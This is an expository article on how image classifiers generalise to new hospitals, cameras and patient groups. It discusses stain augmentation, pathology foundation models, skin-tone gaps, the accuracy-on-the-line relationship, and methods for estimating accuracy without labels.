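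The test at the training hospitals is easy because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap by two-thirds of their width. A new slide from one of those hospitals would probably be harder. Koh and colleagues also measured the shift by adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data. Accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The added slide supplied only about 5,000 patches, compared with 302,436 from the other hospitals, so a large part of the original loss came from having no examples from the fifth hospital.

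The standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points at the fifth hospital, so two networks trained in exactly the same way could easily differ by ten points there. Accuracy at the fourth hospital varied much less and wasn't a reliable guide to which networks were better. A developer who trains one network and checks it at one outside hospital may therefore get a misleading result. The variation between runs also makes methods hard to compare. Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points is well within the uncertainty of a ten-run average, while CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is probably real.

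### Changing the colour of the stain

Pathologists dye tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's procedure, the dyes and the scanner. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between these hospitals.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* by changing image colours during training. Their method, stain colour jitter, estimates the amount of each dye from a pixel's colour, alters those amounts at random and converts the result back into an image. The network then trains on the same tissue in many shades, so a particular shade is no longer a useful clue.

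| Training | Training hospitals | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, from scratch | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| CORAL | 92.3% | 62.3% |
| Generic distortions (RandAugment) | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with stain colour jitter | 99.4% | 97.1% |

Colour jitter raised accuracy at the fifth hospital by 25.3 points and reduced the gap between it and the training hospitals from 24.1 points to 6.2. Jitter changes only the colour, so this is good evidence that colour caused most of the loss. Some of the gain is probably a general improvement, since accuracy at the training hospitals rose too, by 7.4 points.

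The fine-tuned CLIP did even better without any special treatment of colour, and adding jitter improved it by only 1.1 points. Pretraining seems to have given CLIP much of the robustness that the small network got from training on altered images. Still, CLIP's error rate rose from 0.5% at the training hospitals to 4.0% at the fifth hospital.

Patients differ between these hospitals too. At two of the training hospitals, most patients had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later one. The stage affects how tumours look, so a network needs some features that vary from hospital to hospital. Gao and colleagues study this with a simplified model in which an image has four parts:

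$$x = f(x_{\text{obj}},\, x_{\text{noise}},\, x_{\text{robust}},\, x_{\text{spu}}).$$

The first two vary in the same way at every hospital, and only $x_{\text{obj}}$ helps with the diagnosis. The other two differ between hospitals. $x_{\text{robust}}$ contains useful differences, such as signs of the cancer's stage, and $x_{\text{spu}}$ contains useless ones, such as the stain. With only three training hospitals, the stain's shade may correlate with the cancer's stage by chance. More patches from the same hospitals wouldn't correct this, but changing the shade at random removes the correlation.

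One might instead randomise everything that differs between hospitals. In a linear version of the model, Gao and colleagues prove that this raises the expected error above the lowest achievable level by

$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of a feature between hospitals, $\gamma^2$ is that variance divided by the variance within a hospital, and $\beta_{\text{robust}}$ measures how much the useful differences matter for the outcome. The number of hospitals doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting data from more of them would not remove the extra error. If $\gamma^2$ is 10, the value in the researchers' simulations, the extra error is 91% of the variation in outcomes that comes from real differences between hospitals.

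Gao and colleagues tested this idea on camera-trap images instead of tissue. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds during training raised macro F1 at unseen cameras from 30.2 to 34.7. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed the species, which roughly preserved its habitat, raised it to 36.5. The extra 1.8 points support the idea, although changing backgrounds without this restriction had already produced most of the gain.

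### What pretrained pathology models learn about the hospital

Pathology now has its own foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many tissue images, mostly without labels. They are meant to let a hospital train a simple classifier on their features. For this to work at a new hospital, the features should depend more on the disease than on the laboratory.

To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, then calculated

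$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}},$$

adding up both counts over all patches. If 30 of the 50 neighbours typically share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, R is 0.75. The ten models included Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74, UNI2-h, which scored 0.93, and Virchow2, which scored 1.2. Virchow2 was the only one above 1.

Same-type and same-centre pairs are equally common in this set of patches, so features with no information about either would also give an index R of about 1. A model with an R near 1 is therefore not necessarily useful, and one has to look at accuracy as well. A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's features correctly identified the cancer type for 83.0% of patches and the medical centre for 99.3%.

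Some wrong diagnoses also came from matching patches by centre instead of by tumour. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives a patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and looked at the neighbours responsible for each mistake. For the two cancers with images from all five centres, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

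The study doesn't measure accuracy at an unseen hospital, and a model can encode which laboratory an image came from without relying on that information much. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which tests such models on prostate cancer, summarises more direct evidence from Kömen and colleagues, who examined 20 models. Performance still dropped between medical centres after the researchers standardised the stains and corrected the features for differences between centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) notes that centres also differ in surgical technique and scanner hardware; standardising colours can't remove those differences.

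*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pretrained models with ordinary ResNets, using eleven realistic distortions and a test that prevented similar images from appearing in both the training and test data. The pretrained models were consistently more robust and generalised better. Making them larger brought diminishing returns, and medium-sized ones such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or beat the largest. The amount of training data may matter more than network size. It correlated with robustness (0.69) across Kömen and colleagues' 20 models, though models trained on more data may also be better in other ways.

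### Skin tone

Comparing a model's accuracy across patient groups requires a different test, with enough images from each group. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) ran an influential test of this kind outside medicine in *Gender Shades*. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of face photographs and 86.2% of another. They then assembled a collection balanced by sex and skin type and used it to test three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women would have had little effect on the average error rate in a test on either of the older collections. An obvious possible cause of the programs' errors is that their training data included too few darker-skinned women, but these results alone don't establish it.

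Daneshjou and colleagues ran a similar test in dermatology in 2022 with Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection meant to include a wider range of skin tones. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-imaging methods, existing diagnostic models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed the diagnoses. A doctor judging from the photograph alone might make more mistakes on some skin tones than on others, which would make the labels unreliable for comparing the models' performance across skin tones.

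Fine-tuning the models on suitable images narrowed the gap between skin tones. This suggests that missing training data caused part of the gap, because extra training should have helped less if disease were simply harder to see on darker skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* mentions a case consistent with this, in which a model trained mainly on East Asian patients did poorly on White American patients. But the two groups may also have differed in their cameras, clinics and diseases.

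*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier studies to estimate the usual size of the gap, and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. This means a model would correctly rank about seven fewer of every 100 pairs of one diseased and one healthy example. Results were best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphones, so a patient with darker skin who uses a phone app may face both problems.

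With skin images, a new clinic can also change the diseases a model has to recognise. In a 2019 competition, the best program's balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally, fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set closer to clinical practice. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes that diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult. Better handling of lighting or cameras can't recover the accuracy lost on those diagnoses.

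Measuring these gaps is difficult because most collections don't record skin type. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a count in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. The usual label is the Fitzpatrick type, which doctors devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, questions whether different people assign it consistently enough for fairness tests. It also notes that the Diverse Dermatology Images collection is small, which makes scores for individual skin types imprecise.

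Large pretrained models still perform differently across patient groups on chest X-rays. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that these disparities can be wider for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women. The models' features often contain information about a patient's demographic group even when nobody supplied it. A network can therefore use race and sex even if they are left out of the training data, just as Zech and colleagues' networks used the hospital without being given its name.

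## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

A developer choosing between models usually compares them on held-out images from the training sources, because those are the images with labels. The model that is most accurate on those images is the right choice for a new source only if the ranking stays the same there. On the tumour patches from five hospitals it often didn't, since networks trained in the same way could easily differ by ten percentage points in accuracy at the fifth hospital. But John Miller and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the ranking stays almost the same under many other shifts.

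### A line through hundreds of models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They tested each model on familiar and shifted data and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transform of both axes.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where models have little room left to improve. The fitted line is

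$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. Here is an invented example with b = 1 and a = −0.5, so that the shift lowers every model's probit by half a unit.

| Familiar accuracy | Probit | Probit on new data | Accuracy on new data | Fall in points | Relative increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 19.1 | 62% |
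| 84.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 15.0 | 94% |
| 93.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 9.2 | 137% |
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 4.4 | 194% |

The four models rank in the same order on familiar and new data. Better models lose fewer points of accuracy on the new data, but their error increases by a larger proportion. These two measures would therefore give opposite rankings of the models' robustness, although all four models are on the same line.

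The fit was tightest for new test sets that imitate an old one. On reproductions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models (R² above 0.99). Among shifts of place or time, the fit was nearly as tight for the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS, with an R² of 0.984 across 162 models. For the camera traps in iWildCam, R² was 0.881 for 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for 63 networks trained from scratch. The iWildCam trend was also less regular when Miller and colleagues split the familiar images into training and test sets differently.

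Accuracy can be much lower on new data than on familiar data even when a line closely fits the relationship between the two. FMoW has one of the tightest fits, yet Koh and colleagues' standard model scored 26 points lower in its worst region on the later satellite images. The fit also covers a wide range of models, including poor ones, so it is less useful for ranking two good models whose scores are a point apart.

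### Effective robustness

On FMoW and several other datasets, changing the network's size, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line without lifting them off it. To find out whether a training method does more than that, one has to compare its score with the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a model f as

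$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big),$$

where β gives the accuracy on new data that the line predicts.

Suppose a developer retrains the 93.3% model from the invented table with a new method, and the retrained model scores 84.1% on familiar data and 75.0% on new data. The line predicts 69.1% on new data, so the model's effective robustness is 5.9 points. But the original model scored 84.1% on new data, so the method lowered accuracy there by 9.1 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness. They say a useful method should be positive on both measures, but few of the models they tested were.

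Effective robustness alone is easy to obtain because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a model can rise above the line by sometimes answering at random. If the best model in the table guessed on half of the images in a task with two equally common classes, it would score 73.9% on familiar data and 71.7% on new data. The line predicts about 55.5% on new data, so the model would have 16 points of effective robustness, even though guessing made it less accurate on both.

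### When the more accurate model does worse

The clearest exception among real shifts is Camelyon17, the tumour-patch dataset. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this scatter, but strong augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it. Miller and colleagues suspected that near-identical images contribute. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures made scores on new data scatter more. The 85,054 test patches from the fifth hospital come from only ten slides, so they may behave like a much smaller test set.

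Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a pattern in this scatter. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. Among the classifiers built on any one network, those that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the fifth hospital.

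Accuracy at the training hospitals differed very little between classifiers, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty whenever two of them relied on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy, which made the inverse trend obvious. As accuracy at the training hospitals increased, accuracy at the fifth hospital first rose and then fell.

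Selecting only well-trained models can hide this. In another invented example, two networks each have one classifier whose training stopped early and one that was fully trained.

| | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, stopped early | 94.8% | 72% |
| Network A, fully trained | 95.0% | 68% |
| Network B, stopped early | 94.8% | 86% |
| Network B, fully trained | 95.0% | 82% |

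Full training lowers accuracy at the new hospital for both networks. A researcher who keeps only the fully trained classifiers sees two models with 95.0% accuracy on familiar data and very different accuracy at the new hospital, which looks like noise. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled the ten networks, their inverse trends also became a vertical line, with similar accuracy on familiar data and widely varying accuracy on new data. An earlier large study had reported the same vertical line and concluded that no trade-off existed.

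Teney and colleagues explain the trade-off with features that are reliable at the training sources and unreliable elsewhere. Suppose the right answer y has a variance of 1, and a feature equals y plus noise with standard deviation α. At the training sources α is 0.5. The best weight for the feature is then 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and using it cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. At a new source α is 2. A model that keeps the weight of 0.8 now has an error of 0.2² + 0.8² × 2² = 2.6, while a model that ignores the feature has an error of 1. They prove for linear models in general that adding such a feature always lowers the error on familiar data, and raises it on new data if the feature's reliability changes enough. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can also reverse the correlation when the data contain many irrelevant features for a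 model to fit.

It is unclear how often this happens. Teney and colleagues report inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, but three of the five contain text or hospital records, and a fourth shows birds pasted onto swapped backgrounds. Only Yearbook has both photographs and a natural shift. On Yearbook, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models. This fits the earlier finding that convolutional and residual networks kept their lead on later decades.

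Average accuracy can also hide groups of new images on which models that do better on familiar data do worse. If a better model gains 10 points on nine-tenths of the new images and loses 20 on the rest, its average still rises by 7. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets and found groups of images on which the linear trend breaks down. The groups were coherent in content, which matters because any search through thousands of images will turn up some that better models get wrong. Someone who works with one region or one kind of patient may see only images from such a group.

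### Why a line appears at all

Older theory limits how far the two accuracies can differ, by a distance between the two datasets, but allows any pattern within that limit. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Two classes form round clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ, and a classifier divides them with a flat boundary whose direction is θ. Its accuracy depends only on how many standard deviations separate each centre from the boundary, and this number is the probit of the accuracy. The shift multiplies the centres by α, moves them by β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Then

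$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

With thousands of features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any boundary that doesn't depend on it, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls on one line with slope α/γ.

The model also predicts that accuracies should stop following the line when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel and 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. The results support the model for artificial noise, but a new location or hospital changes images in much less orderly ways.

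Mania and Sra offer another explanation, based on how similar models are. As Teney and colleagues summarise it, models' accuracies on the two datasets fall along a line if each image is about as likely to occur in the new data as in the old, and if weaker models seldom correctly classify images that stronger models get wrong. Ordinary networks tend to make the same mistakes. The 24 classifiers that Teney and colleagues forced to use different features are less likely to do so, which may be why the trade-off was so clear among them.

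A third explanation is that the line comes from the choice of test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks with a line lack the shifts that make shortcuts harmful, and that this is why standard training often does best on them. If so, the failure of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on camera traps and satellite images is weak evidence about how they would do where shortcuts are harmful. But if shortcuts do little harm at most new cameras, an ecologist will gain little from a method that removes them, even if it does well on a harder test.

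### Pretraining, and shifts that aren't new to the model

In the model of clouds, a classifier can rise above the line if its training data contained information about Δ, the direction of the shift. Pretraining can supply that information. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on iWildCam follow a different line from networks trained from scratch, and Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar camera angles. That would also explain why pretraining didn't move networks off the line on FMoW, where every picture is taken from overhead.

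Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that changing the size of a training set, without changing the kind of pictures in it, leaves effective robustness the same. They attribute CLIP's advantage to which pictures it trained on. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) mentions an earlier observation that models with far more training data lie above the line. The two findings are compatible if the larger collections were also broader.

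The meaning of a good score therefore depends on what the model was trained on. Drawings are new to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but the training data of a model pretrained on captioned web pictures probably included thousands of them. That model's high score on drawings shows that broad training data work, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle images of a kind its data lacked, such as pictures of a braille note-taker or the view from a newly installed camera.

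The line can also mislead when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on another collection, YFCC. For a YFCC model, ImageNet is already a shift from the training data. If the model scores low on ImageNet, the line predicts a low score on the shifted test too, and the model looks robust partly because the first shift lowered that prediction.

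Some of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to familiarity. Miller and colleagues took ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and its reproductions. These networks also scored lower on the reproductions, though the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10, so the reproductions' images are probably harder for current networks in general.

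### ImageNet accuracy and practical tasks

Developers often choose a pretrained network by its ImageNet score, which assumes that networks will rank in the same order when both the task and the images change. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six tasks whose images didn't come from the web. The table covers the networks with ImageNet accuracies above 70%. As for Dollar Street, the slope is the number of points gained per point on ImageNet, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

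| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech camera traps (CCT-20) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma in skin images | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Only the first two tasks improved noticeably, and even their correlations were weak. A ten-point gain in ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of about one point on the camera traps. On Dollar Street, where models were used without fine-tuning, the slope was 0.53.

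A flat slope can mean that a task has no room for improvement. That is probably the reason for EuroSAT, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The eye-image task did have room for improvement, since the winner of a public competition on it scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. With stronger augmentation, larger images and extra data, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896, but the deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, reached only 0.890. The relationship with ImageNet accuracy also depends on the measure, since the melanoma results followed it more closely when Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt scored them by accuracy instead of AUC.

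The camera-trap test used only the familiar cameras, so it doesn't show whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet do better at new ones. Scores at familiar cameras have risen slowly since 2018, when Beery and colleagues' classifier scored 80.9% at its training sites. A large CLIP model with extra augmentation reached 83.4% in this test, although the two selections of images differ slightly.

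Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did consistently better on other datasets collected from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt suggest that progress on ImageNet transfers mainly to other web images. For five of the six practical tasks, a network's average score on the others helped predict its score beyond what its ImageNet accuracy could predict. A developer with an unusual kind of image may therefore learn more from results on other unusual images than from the ImageNet ranking.

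### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled images from a new source are usually easy to get, and several methods use them to predict a model's accuracy on that source. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold using labelled familiar images. If the model gets 80% of those images right, the threshold is the confidence that 80% of them exceed. If 65% of the new images exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 65%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. When different models' accuracies on familiar and new data fall along a line, their agreement tends to follow nearly the same line, so a line fitted to agreement can be used to predict accuracy.

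In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 datasets. They measured how well each method ranked the models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7. The table gives the results for two methods and how many of the ten were effective.

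| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW | Later years, regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita | New cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Worst-served group of patients, chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

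The methods did best on artificially damaged images, which most earlier studies had used to test them. On FMoW, ATC ranked the models almost perfectly, but the line relating familiar to new accuracy implies that accuracy on familiar images already does that. The benchmark doesn't include a plain ranking by familiar accuracy among its ten methods, so it doesn't show how much the unlabelled images add. A substitute for familiar accuracy would be most useful on Camelyon17, where familiar accuracy is a poor guide, but choosing the models that agreed most would have favoured the worse ones.

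Another likely cause of the CheXpert result is that everyone in the tested group is ill. One of the ten methods, COTT, compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in familiar data. A perfect model would call every patient in the group ill, and COTT would rate it badly because that is far from the familiar mix. COTT's correlation was −0.85. The method works only if the mix of labels stays much the same, but the mix often changes at a new hospital or camera.

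To judge whether a model is good enough, a developer needs an estimate of its accuracy as well as a ranking. A newer method, *ALSA* (2025), kept its average error below 10 points on every dataset tested, while each rival exceeded that on at least one. An error of that size could still hide the 6.7-point fall in average accuracy on FMoW. No method can be right for every shift, because concept shift can change the correct labels without changing the images.

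*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) studies models that give a set of possible labels, such as "coyote or dog". Conformal prediction uses labelled familiar images to make these sets large enough to contain the right label at a target rate, say 90% of the time. On new data the true rate may be lower, and Correia and Louizos calculate how large the shortfall could be, averaged over all target rates. They don't need to know the right label of a new image, because its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores the model gives to the possible labels. These limits can be wide. A narrower pair worked well in practice but carries no guarantee.

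### Choosing a model for a new source

Accuracy on familiar data is a reasonable basis for choosing between models with the same pretraining and training images if two conditions hold. In earlier tests on similar new sources, accuracy on the new data must have followed a line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data, and the models' scores must differ by more than the scatter around that line. Satellite images from later years meet these conditions best, while images from a new hospital don't meet them. On the tumour patches, for example, CORAL did best at the training hospitals and worst at the fifth. On the Terra Incognita cameras, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's standard models scored about seven points lower when chosen by accuracy on familiar data than when chosen by accuracy at the new camera. Some of that difference is luck in picking the highest of many scores, but some probably arises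 because choosing by familiar accuracy missed better models.

Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show how far their accuracy will fall, because a and b have to be estimated from labelled images of the new source. These values can differ between sources of the same kind. The standard iWildCam model was nine points less accurate at one set of new cameras than at another, so a line fitted to the easier set would have overestimated accuracy on the harder one.

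A small labelled sample can fill this gap. With 200 photographs chosen at random from separate bursts, an ecologist can measure an accuracy of about 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. This is precise enough to detect a fall of 20 points, but not to distinguish two models whose accuracies differ by two points. For that comparison, the thousands of labelled photographs from the old cameras may be more useful, provided the linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new cameras holds.
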